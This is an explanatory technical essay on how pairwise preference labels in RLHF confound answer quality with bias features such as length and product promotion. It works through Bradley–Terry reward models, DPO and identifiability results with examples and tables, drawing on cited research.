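# Why pairwise preference labels cannot separate quality from bias, and how the reward model inherits the confound

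## What does a pairwise comparison record, and how does a reward model learn from it?

A chat model such as ChatGPT begins as a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Predicting text well does not by itself make a model's answers helpful or honest, so developers train the model further. They usually start by training it on good answers that people have written. Later, people or other AI models choose between answers to the same prompt, and the developers train the model to give answers more like the chosen ones. This later stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

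A preference label records which of two answers a rater chose, but not why. If the chosen answers also tend to be longer, more flattering or more promotional, the labels alone cannot show whether raters chose them for their quality or for one of those other traits.

### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France. The language model being trained, called the policy, assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the developers sample two answers from it. In Lambert's example, from the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* in his RLHF course, these are "Paris." and "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower." The annotator, a person or AI model who chooses between them, prefers the second. The dataset gains one entry containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Zhao (2026) writes this triple as (x, y⁺,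 y⁻) in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of its InstructGPT models, describes the same procedure on a large scale. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and gathered about 33,000 prompts for this stage, some from customers and some from the contractors. To speed up the work, each contractor ranked between four and nine answers at once. The developers split every ranking into pairs, so four answers gave six comparisons and nine gave 36.

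The triple does not record why the annotator preferred one answer. In the Paris example, the annotator may have valued the extra facts or may have assumed that the longer answer was more thorough. The triple also does not record which features the annotator noticed, so someone who checked the date 987 and someone who skipped over it leave identical entries. It omits the annotator's instructions as well. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness when it collected training labels but asked its contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, and a stored triple does not show which rule applied.

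The label usually omits the strength of the preference too. Some interfaces do collect it, such as the one used in early work on Anthropic's Claude models, which had an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. But as Lambert explains, almost everyone reduces such grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Near-ties are common, and they then count as much as obvious wins. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment with the method, found significant disagreement even between annotators who shared an understanding of the task and tried to be consistent, especially over similar answers. In the InstructGPT project, the contractors who produced the training labels agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a second annotator would have reversed roughly one label in four.

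Developers collect comparisons despite these losses because people find scores hard to give. In Zhao's example, an annotator may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident that it is safer or more accurate than the alternative. Comparing is also easier than writing, and a person who could not write a good poem can often pick the better of two. Developers need preferences less for mathematics and code, where they can check the answer or run the program. They rely on comparisons most for tone, clarity and taste, where quality is also hardest to check independently.

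### From choices to scores

Training needs a number for each answer, and the labels contain only winners and losers. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for the analysis of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a score and that the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

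x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. P means probability, ≻ means "wins against", and the vertical bar means "given". The logistic function σ turns any difference t into a number between 0 and 1, with e ≈ 2.718. If the first answer scores 3 and the second scores 1, the difference is 2 and σ(2) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88, so annotators should choose the first answer about 88% of the time. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%.

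Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions about annotators that leads to this formula. Every answer has a fixed true score. Each annotator adds a personal error to each answer's score and picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between the two errors is random and follows the same logistic distribution, centred on zero, for every prompt and every pair. This last assumption matters for bias because errors centred on zero cancel out over many annotators, but a preference for long answers that most annotators share does not, and the formula has no separate term for it.

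A reward model is a model that learns to supply the scores. Developers commonly start from a language model that has already learned to follow instructions and replace its last layer, the part that predicts words, with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the model to make the following loss as small as possible:

L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

E is the average over all triples in the dataset, log is the natural logarithm, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the chosen and rejected answers. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice. The loss is small when that probability is high.

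| Score of chosen answer minus score of rejected answer | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss on this pair |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 |

Each training step raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the push is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the opposite choice. That probability is 0.12 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and 0.88 when it scores 2 points lower. Pairs that the model orders differently from the annotator therefore dominate the training, even when the annotator chose badly, because the calculation does not account for the quality of the choice.

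The probabilities and the loss depend only on the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 points to every answer to one prompt would change neither. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a raw score of 5 does not mean that an answer is good in any absolute sense. OpenAI had to choose a zero point for the InstructGPT reward model, so it shifted the scores to make answers written by its contractors average 0.

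Reward modelling also has to score answers with very little data on each one, a difficulty that the original use of Bradley–Terry did not have. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chat models, uses the formula to rank whole models. Sun and colleagues cite a count of 130 models in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model, which is enough to estimate each model's score from its own record. In a reward-modelling dataset, a given answer typically appears in only one comparison, and one win is little evidence of its strength. The reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared. It can do so only by relying on properties that answers share, much as sports analysts rate a new team by its players and budget. In text, these properties include correctness and clarity, but also length and tone.

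Developers check the reward model by setting some labelled pairs aside from training and computing held-out accuracy, the share of these pairs on which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher. This measures agreement with annotators. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warns of the limits of a similar test, in which the people who supplied the training labels also judge the finished model. Success on that test shows that the model fits those people's judgements well, but doesn't show whether the judgements capture what the developers care about.

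### Three uses of the labels

The best-known use is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left unchecked, this can drive the policy towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers charge it for moving away from the reference policy, the version from which it started. They maximise

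E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is the reference policy, and E is now the average over prompts and over the answers that π gives. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over those same answers, and it is zero when the two policies agree. The number β sets the price of moving away. The best possible policy has a simple form: it multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1, a lead of 2 points multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 7.4, and with β = 0.5 by about 55. The size of a score therefore matters as well as the order. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out, two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still lead to different policies.

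Best-of-N needs no further training of the policy. The developer samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Only the order of the scores matters. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever raises the reward model's score.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the best policy under the KL-penalised objective and solved for the reward. The result is r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt that term cancels. They could then put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry loss:

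L(π) = −E[log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)))]

Training on this loss raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, measured against the reference policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as simpler to implement and more stable to train. The method uses the same labels and the same assumption about how annotators choose, so leaving out the reward model does not remove a bias in the labels.

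### Quality, bias features and confounds

Quality means the properties the choice ought to measure, such as correctness and usefulness, judged by a standard outside the label. For the Paris answers, we could check the date in a history book and use the user's purpose to judge whether the date belonged in the answer at all. A bias feature is a property that correlates with being chosen but doesn't make the answer better. Common examples are length, flattery and product promotion.

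Whether a property counts as a bias feature depends on the prompt. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) give the example of conciseness, which readers value more in a summary than in creative writing. Length can also accompany quality, because a complete explanation often takes more words. Lamparth and colleagues formally define a feature as spurious if the expected true reward does not change with it once the prompt and all other listed features are fixed. They concede that length may not meet this definition, because it can be a mediator, a step through which something else, such as added detail, affects the value of an answer. Calling length a bias feature therefore refers only to the part of its appeal that does not come from a better answer.

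In strict causal usage, a "confounder" is normally a common cause of two things, which makes them go together even if neither affects the other. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, found a clear formal definition of confounding in the literature but no consensus on what a confounder is, and compared several candidate definitions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a case that fits the strict sense. Medical experts tend to ask specialised questions, which draw answers full of jargon, and they also tend to prefer such answers. Their expertise therefore influences both the answers being compared and the choice between them.

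A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the same structure. A hidden variable, user engagement, raises both the quality of an answer's content and its length. The simulated preference depends on content alone, but a reward model that receives the exact length and only a noisy measure of content still learns to reward length. Strictly speaking, the confounder is engagement, and length is only correlated with quality. Papers on reward models often use the word more loosely, for any feature that correlates with quality in the data. Lamparth and colleagues, for instance, describe features as "confounded" when they are consistent with the observed rankings but still distort the scores.

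For preference labels, the broader sense of "confound" is more useful. Quality and a bias feature are confounded when they are mixed in the labels so that either could explain the choices, even without a hidden common cause. In the Paris comparison, the winning answer has more facts and more words, and the stored triple does not record which of them decided the choice.

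## Why do the same labels fit both quality and bias as the explanation?

Suppose two assistants answer every prompt in a dataset. One is stronger and also recommends its maker's products. When a user asks how to track household spending, the stronger assistant explains a workable method and adds that its maker's budgeting app does this automatically. The weaker assistant gives a muddled method and recommends nothing. All the comparisons follow this pattern, so the better answer is always the one that promotes a product. Annotators choose the stronger assistant's answer 88% of the time.

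Let q be 1 for a good answer and 0 for a poor one, and let s be 1 for a promotional answer and 0 for a plain one. A simple reward model with room for both features is

r = a·q + b·s

where training has to find the weights a and b. The good promotional answer scores a + b and the poor plain answer scores 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model an 88% win rate means a gap of 2 points, since σ(2) ≈ 0.88. The labels therefore supply one equation for two unknowns:

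a + b = 2

The weights (2, 0) satisfy it by attributing the preference to quality alone, (0, 2) to promotion alone, and (1, 1) to both equally. So do (1.5, 0.5) and even (3, −1), which penalises promotion. With any of these weights, the model gives the good answer an 88% chance of being preferred in every pair in the dataset, and the average loss is about 0.37. Held-out accuracy can't distinguish these models either. On new pairs from the same two assistants, they all score the good answer higher and match the annotators' labels 88% of the time.

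More labels of this kind would only make the 88% estimate more precise. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the same kind would determine it. Here the sum a + b is identifiable, but the individual weights a and b are not.

The candidates disagree once an answer has one feature without the other:

| Comparison | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good promotional answer beats poor plain one | 88% | 88% | 88% |
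| Good plain answer beats poor promotional one | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| Good promotional answer beats good plain one | 50% | 73% | 88% |

Only the first row occurs in the dataset. A developer who wants a helpful assistant without advertising needs the second row to be right, but the labels contain no information about it.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) make the same argument in causal terms in *RRM*. They define "artifacts" as properties, such as length or bold type, that do not depend on the prompt, and prove that ordinary reward-model training cannot always determine whether an artifact influences the annotator's choice. Their proof uses an extreme case like the one above, in which the artifact is exactly proportional to the quality signal. The model can then shift some weight from the quality signal to the artifact without changing any predicted probability.

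### How training settles on one answer

Training still has to return one pair of weights, and it usually does this by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In every pair of the example, the two answers differ by exactly 1 in both q and s, so each step moves a and b by the same amount. If both weights start at 0, the model at first predicts that annotators choose the good answer 50% of the time. They actually choose it 88% of the time, so training raises both weights. The steps shrink as the prediction approaches 88%, and training ends at (1, 1).

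Gradient descent never changes the difference a − b, so the starting weights determine which solution it reaches. A model that started at (1, 0) would finish at (1.5, 0.5). *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) shows that, for linear models whose loss reaches its minimum at a finite value, gradient descent ends at the solution closest to the starting weights, whatever the step size or batch size. The average loss in the example has such a minimum, at a + b = 2, and (1, 1) is the point on that line closest to (0, 0).

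The even split therefore comes from the arithmetic of training and is not evidence about the annotators. It also depends on how strongly the model represents each feature. If s were 2 for promotional answers instead of 1, each step would move b twice as far as a, and training would end at a = 0.4 and b = 0.8. Promotion would then supply 1.6 of the 2 points, and the model would predict that a good plain answer beats a poor promotional one only 23% of the time. A neural network builds its own internal features instead of being given quality and promotion as inputs, and a conspicuous feature can receive more than its share of the credit in the same way.

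### An indifferent annotator and a swayed one

Two different annotators could have produced these labels. An indifferent annotator ignores promotion and chooses as if the weights were (2, 0). Promotion accompanies quality only because the stronger assistant happens to advertise. A swayed annotator favors both quality and promotion and chooses as if the weights were (1, 1), perhaps because a named product makes an answer look more practical. On the original pairs, both annotators choose the good answer 88% of the time.

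If the annotators are indifferent, the choice of pairs causes the problem, and a developer can correct it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from robotics. A user wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough for toys, and every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one. A reward model can correctly predict every training choice from colour alone. If it is later given a large blue box and a small red one, it may score the small box higher. Including that pair in training would have exposed the error.

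The same fix works for the two assistants. The developer adds pairs that compare a good plain answer with a poor promotional one. Indifferent annotators choose the good plain answer 88% of the time, which gives a second equation, a − b = 2. Combined with a + b = 2, this gives a = 2 and b = 0.

The repaired dataset has overlap, meaning that all combinations of quality and promotion occur among the compared answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state a version of this condition for the underlying features of prompts and answers. They also assume that each label records the choice the annotator would make between the two answers shown, that the features capture everything that affects the reward, and that no hidden factor influences both the annotators' tastes and the answers they see. Under these assumptions, the choices recorded for each combination of features predict what annotators would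 choose between new answers with the same features. No analysis can separate the effects of two features that always occur together, and if they usually do, separating them takes a lot of data.

The additional pairs measure the weights just as well when annotators are swayed. The good plain answer now wins 50% of the time, so a − b = 0 and both weights are 1. The reward model gives promotion one point because annotators behave as if it were worth one point. The estimate contains no statistical error that better data could remove. To call that point a bias, the developer needs a standard of quality from outside the labels, such as a test of whether the advice works or a rule that a recommendation must suit the user's needs.

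A poor fit would not reveal the problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models annotators with limited time and attention. In this model the gap in score that an annotator acts on is

η + β·Δ

where Δ is the gap in quality that careful evaluation would find, β is how much of that gap the annotator's attention picks up, and η is a leaning that doesn't depend on quality. Suppose β is the same for all pairs and η comes from a fixed attraction that each answer has, such as a familiar format. The Bradley–Terry model then fits the choices exactly, and each answer's fitted reward is β times its quality plus its attraction. In the example, β = 1, a quality gap of 1 and a promotional attraction of 1 reproduce the swayed annotator. So do β = 0.5 and a quality gap of 2, which would mean that annotators missed half of the difference in quality.

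Xing proves that for any quality assigned to each answer and any assumed levels of attention, some set of leanings reproduces the observed choices exactly. A larger reward model cannot resolve this ambiguity, because it fits the same probabilities.

Some distortions can be detected in the labels. The preference gap from answer A to B plus the gap from B to C should equal the gap from A to C, but the gaps may not add up if annotators notice some differences more readily than others. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes comparing 32 models on Chatbot Arena. They made up 4.2% of the variation in the results, against an average of 2.5% in simulations where every model had a single fixed score. The excess weakened when Xing counted ties as half wins, and pooling many prompts and voters could also have produced it. But a constant attraction to promotion leaves the gaps consistent,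 so this check can't detect an annotator swayed by it.

### What comparisons determine in general

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general way to tell when such ambiguity matters. Many reward functions can fit the same data, even if the data are unlimited. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all of these functions lead to the same result.

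The arbitrary zero point of a reward model passes this test. Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant that can differ between prompts, and Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding such a constant doesn't change the best policy under the KL-penalised objective. The constant multiplies the weights of all answers to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are rescaled into probabilities.

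Shifting weight between a and b fails the test. The weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) give identical scores to every answer in the original dataset, but switching from the first pair to the second lowers the score of the good plain answer and raises that of the poor promotional one. Suppose the reference policy gives these two answers equal probability and β, here the penalty for moving away from that policy, is 1. The best policy then favours the good plain answer by about 7 to 1 under (2, 0), and the poor promotional answer by the same margin under (0, 2).

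Skalse and colleagues also worked out what comparisons can determine under ideal conditions. Their results concern trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. A single answer to a prompt is the simplest case. If annotators make errors exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, and unlimited data cover every possible pair of trajectory fragments, the comparisons determine the reward of everything that can actually happen. Comparisons between complete trajectories leave the reward somewhat less precisely determined, and for single answers Lamparth and colleagues equate the remaining ambiguity with the prompt-only shift.

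Annotators' errors are useful because their frequency indicates how much better one answer is than another. An 88% win rate indicates a larger gap than a 73% win rate, whereas labels from an annotator who never erred would show only which answer is better.

Like the worked example, the theorems show that sufficiently varied comparisons can recover both weights. The original dataset lacks that variety because it contains no good plain answers. Skalse and colleagues consider a similar situation, in which a reward learned in one environment is used in another with very different reachable states, and conclude that no guarantee is possible. The learned reward then depends mostly on the tendencies of the learning algorithm, much as the split between a and b depended on the starting weights.

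Tien, He and colleagues studied this kind of failure experimentally in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). Irrelevant features that accompanied the preferred behaviour made it worse, as did noisy preferences. Policies trained on the misidentified rewards generally moved into situations unlike the training data, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low.

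The theorems also assume that annotators choose according to the choice model built into the learning algorithm, an assumption that Skalse and colleagues concede is unlikely to hold perfectly. Even when it does hold, the data recover the reward behind the annotators' choices, which equals quality only if nothing besides quality influences those choices.

### Is quality simply what annotators prefer?

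A developer might reply that the swayed annotator isn't making a mistake. People may welcome a product recommendation that saves them work, and tone and taste can often be judged only by what people like. On this view, quality is what people prefer, promotion is part of quality, and a reward model with weights (1, 1) is correct.

This reply does not fix a model trained on the original pairs. If the annotators are indifferent to promotion, gradient descent from equal weights still ends at (1, 1), so the model misrepresents the preferences that are supposed to define quality.

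For swayed annotators, the reply assumes that people reliably choose what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot support this assumption. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents the person's values, and a "planner", which turns those values into actions and includes any irrationality. With a suitable planner, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, even behaviour that is perfectly known. A record of choosing promotional answers therefore fits someone who values promotion and chooses well, someone who values only sound advice but is swayed by advertising, or someone who dislikes advertising but is strongly swayed by it.

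Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanations include absurd ones, such as that a person values nothing and follows a fixed rule. Reversing both the person's values and the planner that turns them into actions also gives an explanation about as simple as the sensible one. Observation cannot supply the normative assumption needed to choose between them, which is a judgement about what counts as a mistake. Their formal setting is a sequence of actions, but the argument also applies to a choice between two answers, since that is behaviour too. They do not think the problem is hopeless, because people often agree about when others are being irrational, which suggests that they share many of the necessary assumptions.

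The rule that preference equals quality is one such assumption, and it has to be justified like any other. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (Gamba, Ha and colleagues, 2026) describes a parallel in Community Notes, the social network X's system for crowd-written fact-checks. The system uses ratings instead of pairwise choices and tries to separate a note's quality from its political appeal. In the paper's model, a rating is the note's quality plus the product of the reviewer's ideology and the note's leaning.

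Gamba and colleagues give an example with a left-leaning note of quality 0.8 and a right-leaning note of quality 0.6. If the analyst moves the neutral point one unit to the right, the qualities become −0.2 and 1.6, which reverses the ranking without changing any rating. In practice, a routine penalty on large values sets the neutral point and pulls it towards the average reviewer. They conclude that this apparently technical step determines whose preferences define quality.

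*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) finds that when developers have no measurement that stands in for the irrelevant features, the unbiased features generally cannot be identified without further assumptions. One result assumes that every annotator responds to all the unbiased features and that no irrelevant feature sways everyone. Quality is then whatever all the annotators respond to. The assumption is reasonable when different irrelevant features sway different people, but it would fail for the two assistants if promotion attracted every annotator.

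A defender of preferences could also appeal to what annotators would choose after careful thought. Xing defines the target of reward learning as the evaluation a person would make after processing all the relevant information under the intended criterion. This definition keeps human judgement as the standard but accepts that the recorded choice may not meet it. If an annotator would change their choice on learning that the assistant's maker owns the recommended app, the recorded choice is not their considered preference.

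An experiment that Xing reanalysed shows how much an outside standard adds. Twenty-five participants made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew every right answer. At the same true difference, participants were more likely to choose a bar if they looked at it for a second longer than the other, by about as much as if it had one more step of real advantage. They may have looked longer partly because they were already leaning towards that bar, so the experiment does not prove that attention caused the shift. But without the known angles, an analyst who saw only the choices could have concluded that the bar was chosen more often because it was closer to the target.

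The reply is strongest where there is nothing like the known angles to check the labels against. If informed annotators like a warmer tone, and users like it for the same reasons, then warmth is part of quality and the reward model should score it higher. Advice about household budgeting is different, because one can check whether the method works and what the app costs. The annotator who preferred the recommendation also has different interests from the user who follows it, because only the user pays for the app.

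## Would more labels separate the two?

In the budgeting example, quality and promotion always varied together, so no number of labels could separate their weights. In most real datasets, the features only tend to go together. Some short answers beat long ones, and some plain answers beat promotional ones. More labels supply more of these exceptions, but whether they are enough depends largely on how accurately the reward model can measure quality.

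### If the model measures both features exactly

Suppose the reward model receives the exact quality and length of every answer. For each pair, put the answers in random order and let Δq and Δs be the first answer's quality and length minus the second's. Scale both differences to have variance (the average squared distance from the mean) 1. Their correlation ρ is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall in proportion.

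The calculation is easiest if annotators report a noisy score gap instead of a choice:

gap = a·Δq + b·Δs + noise

Least squares, the standard way to fit such an equation, picks the weights with the smallest average squared error. To see how precisely it can find b, split Δs into the part that quality predicts, ρ·Δq, and a remainder. The predictable part moves in step with quality and cannot help to separate the weights. Only the remainder can, and its variance is 1 − ρ². With n labels and noise of variance v, the variance of the estimated b is therefore

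v / (n(1 − ρ²))

and the same holds for a.

| Correlation ρ | Variance of each weight, relative to ρ = 0 | Pairs in which the features conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 4.5% |

The last column gives the share of pairs in which one answer is better but the other is longer, using Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's formula for normally distributed differences, ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π. The middle column also shows how many times more labels a developer needs for the same precision. A developer who needs 10,000 labels at ρ = 0 needs about 500,000 at ρ = 0.99. These factors are only approximate for Bradley–Terry training, which fits choices instead of gaps, but the cause is the same.

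Correlation between the features harms the estimate of the total a + b much less than the estimate of how that total splits between a and b. At ρ = 0.9, the variance of the estimated difference a − b is 19 times that of the sum. A model fitted to the dataset can therefore predict its pairs well even though the data leave the split almost undetermined. When the features always varied together, the split was completely undetermined.

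More labels solve the problem here if the dataset has overlap and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's other assumptions, about the labels and hidden factors, hold. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When one fails, data from several different settings can sometimes make up for it.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested weak overlap on UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores answers from 0 to 5 on several criteria. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following and labelled every pair by that rule, with no errors. They built four training sets of 15,000 pairs each. Across the sets, the correlation between the two answers' difference in truthfulness and their difference in instruction-following ranged from 0 to 0.9. The reward model had to infer the scores from the text, using a fixed numerical representation from the language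 model Llama 3 8B. One test set kept the training correlation. The other contained only pairs in which the more truthful answer followed instructions less well, which gave a correlation of −0.8.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Conflicting pairs are harder even at a correlation of 0, because the two score differences partly cancel and leave a smaller gap in reward. As the training correlation rises to 0.9, accuracy on these pairs falls by another 6.7 points. Ordinary held-out accuracy falls by only 1.7 points, so a developer who relied on it would see little sign of the problem. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, close to the value in the third row.

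The experiment included no bias feature. Truthfulness and instruction-following are both parts of quality, and the model weighted them incorrectly. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the decline to a shortage of informative pairs and expect unlimited data to identify the reward. But they kept the number of pairs fixed, so their results cannot show how much of the decline more data would remove. The model also reached only 69% on error-free labels, which suggests that it extracted the two features from the text quite poorly. A larger sample may not solve that separate problem.

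### If the model has to read quality from text

A program can count the words in an answer exactly. Judging whether a budgeting method works takes knowledge that the model may lack, and the text may not contain the evidence at all. Suppose, then, that the model measures length exactly but sees quality only through a noisy reading

m = Δq + error

where the error has variance τ² and is unrelated to quality, length or the annotators' choices. Suppose also that annotators care about nothing but quality, so the true gap is Δq. The correct weights are 1 on quality and 0 on length.

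Least squares chooses a and b so that the remaining prediction error has no correlation with m or with Δs. This gives two equations:

(1 + τ²)·a + ρ·b = 1

ρ·a + b = ρ

On the left, 1 + τ² is the variance of the noisy reading, and ρ is its covariance with length, a measure of how much they vary together. On the right are the covariances of m and Δs with the true gap. From the second equation, b = ρ(1 − a). Putting this into the first gives

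a = (1 − ρ²) / (1 + τ² − ρ²)

b = ρτ² / (1 + τ² − ρ²)

Neither formula depends on the sample size. As labels are added, the estimates converge to these values, and b is zero only if the features are uncorrelated or the model measures quality perfectly.

| Correlation ρ | Weights if τ² = 0.25 (quality, length) | Weights if τ² = 1 (quality, length) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80, 0 | 0.50, 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.78, 0.06 | 0.48, 0.16 |
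| 0.6 | 0.72, 0.17 | 0.39, 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.43, 0.51 | 0.16, 0.76 |

At ρ = 0.6 and τ² = 1, where the measurement error varies as much as quality, length gets a weight of 0.37 and measured quality gets 0.39, even though the annotators in this calculation ignore length and the dataset has overlap. Length gets this weight because it provides information about quality that is missing from the noisy measurement.

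Using length in this way improves predictions as long as the correlation lasts. If all the quantities are normally distributed, a model with these weights picks the better answer in about 79% of pairs, against 75% for a model that uses only the noisy reading of quality. The model that rewards length therefore has higher accuracy on both training and held-out data. If the correlation reverses to −0.6, its accuracy drops to about 61%, while the other model's stays at 75%. A policy trained to earn a high reward can cause such a change by writing longer answers that are no better.

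This is a least-squares analogue of reward-model training, which fits a logistic curve to choices. The exact weights differ in the logistic case, but training still favors using length. If the quantities are normally distributed, the chance that an annotator chooses an answer, given what the model can measure, depends only on a·m + b·Δs. A logistic model that ignored length would therefore predict the choices less well.

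More labels could still help indirectly, because a neural network learns which features to extract from text, and extra data may teach it to recognise quality better and so reduce τ². The formulas apply once that improvement stops. For example, if an answer cites a study that the model cannot look up, the model will not learn whether the study exists from thousands more labels on other answers.

### How DPO comes to rely on a bias feature

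DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified policy in which a weighted sum of an answer's features determines its probability. Some features determine the answer's true worth, and they call the rest spurious. They worked out the weights that DPO would reach with unlimited data. They assumed small score gaps and replaced the logistic curve σ(t) with the straight line ½ + t/4 to get an exact formula.

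For one quality feature and one bias feature, scaled so that the average squared difference in each is 1, their solution for the bias weight reduces to

b = (2/β) · (μₛ − ρμ_q) / (1 − ρ²)

Here μ_q and μ_s are the average amounts by which the chosen answer exceeds the rejected one in quality and in the bias feature. ρ is the correlation between the two differences, and β sets how strongly DPO penalizes moving away from the reference policy.

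The first term, μₛ, is the mean difference. If chosen answers are longer on average, the first training step raises the weight on length, even if length and quality are unrelated. The second term depends on the bias feature's correlation with quality. Moya and colleagues call its effect leakage, because weight meant for quality passes to the bias feature. Leakage can occur even when μₛ is zero.

Because of the minus sign between the terms, the weight on length depends on how much longer chosen answers are than their quality alone would make them. Suppose ρ is 0.6 and chosen answers are better by 0.5 on average. Quality alone would then make them 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 longer. If they are 0.4 longer, length gets a positive weight. If they are no longer than the rejected answers, length gets a negative weight, because at equal quality the shorter answer must have tended to win. A developer who balances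 the lengths of chosen and rejected answers but leaves the correlation in place can therefore end up with a reward model that penalises length. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which tries to cancel the mean effect of style, acknowledges that the leakage remains when factual accuracy and style are correlated.

Moya and colleagues prove that the bias weight is "generically" nonzero whenever there is a mean difference or a correlation, meaning in all cases except where the terms cancel exactly. One important exception occurs when annotators judge by quality alone and length rises in proportion to quality on average. Chosen answers are then longer by exactly ρμ_q, so the terms cancel and a model that measures quality exactly gives length no weight. Without the straight-line approximation, the exception covers more cases. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model in quality alone and the model measures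 quality exactly, zero weight on length always gives the best fit with unlimited data.

The cancellation breaks down if the model has only a noisy reading of quality. Putting the variance 1 + τ² into their equations gives

b = (2μ_q/β) · ρτ² / (1 + τ² − ρ²)

which is the least-squares result multiplied by a constant. It also breaks down if annotators are swayed by length, since chosen answers are then longer than their quality explains. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, an informal account of the same research, claims that the bias weight persists even if the labels match true quality perfectly. That is right for a model that reads quality imperfectly, but too strong as a general statement.

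Moya and colleagues' experiments fit the noisy-reading case better than the favourable one. In one experiment, a small neural network received features that a random nonlinear function had mixed together, so it had to learn to recover quality from them. On test pairs with the correlation reversed, it picked the better option only about 25% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs did not change that figure.

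Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to recommend one of two hotels. Features such as price, distance and star rating determined a hotel's worth. Building age and lobby size did not affect worth but correlated with it at 0.99 in training. The model chose correctly on 92% of pairs like those in training, 74% after the correlation was removed and 64% after it was reversed. At a correlation of 0.99, the variance of the weights is 50 times higher than for unrelated features, so part of this decline may be due to a shortage of training pairs that broke the correlation. The neural network experiment gives stronger evidence about sample size. Both experiments used artificial data, and Moya and colleagues name natural preference data as the next test.

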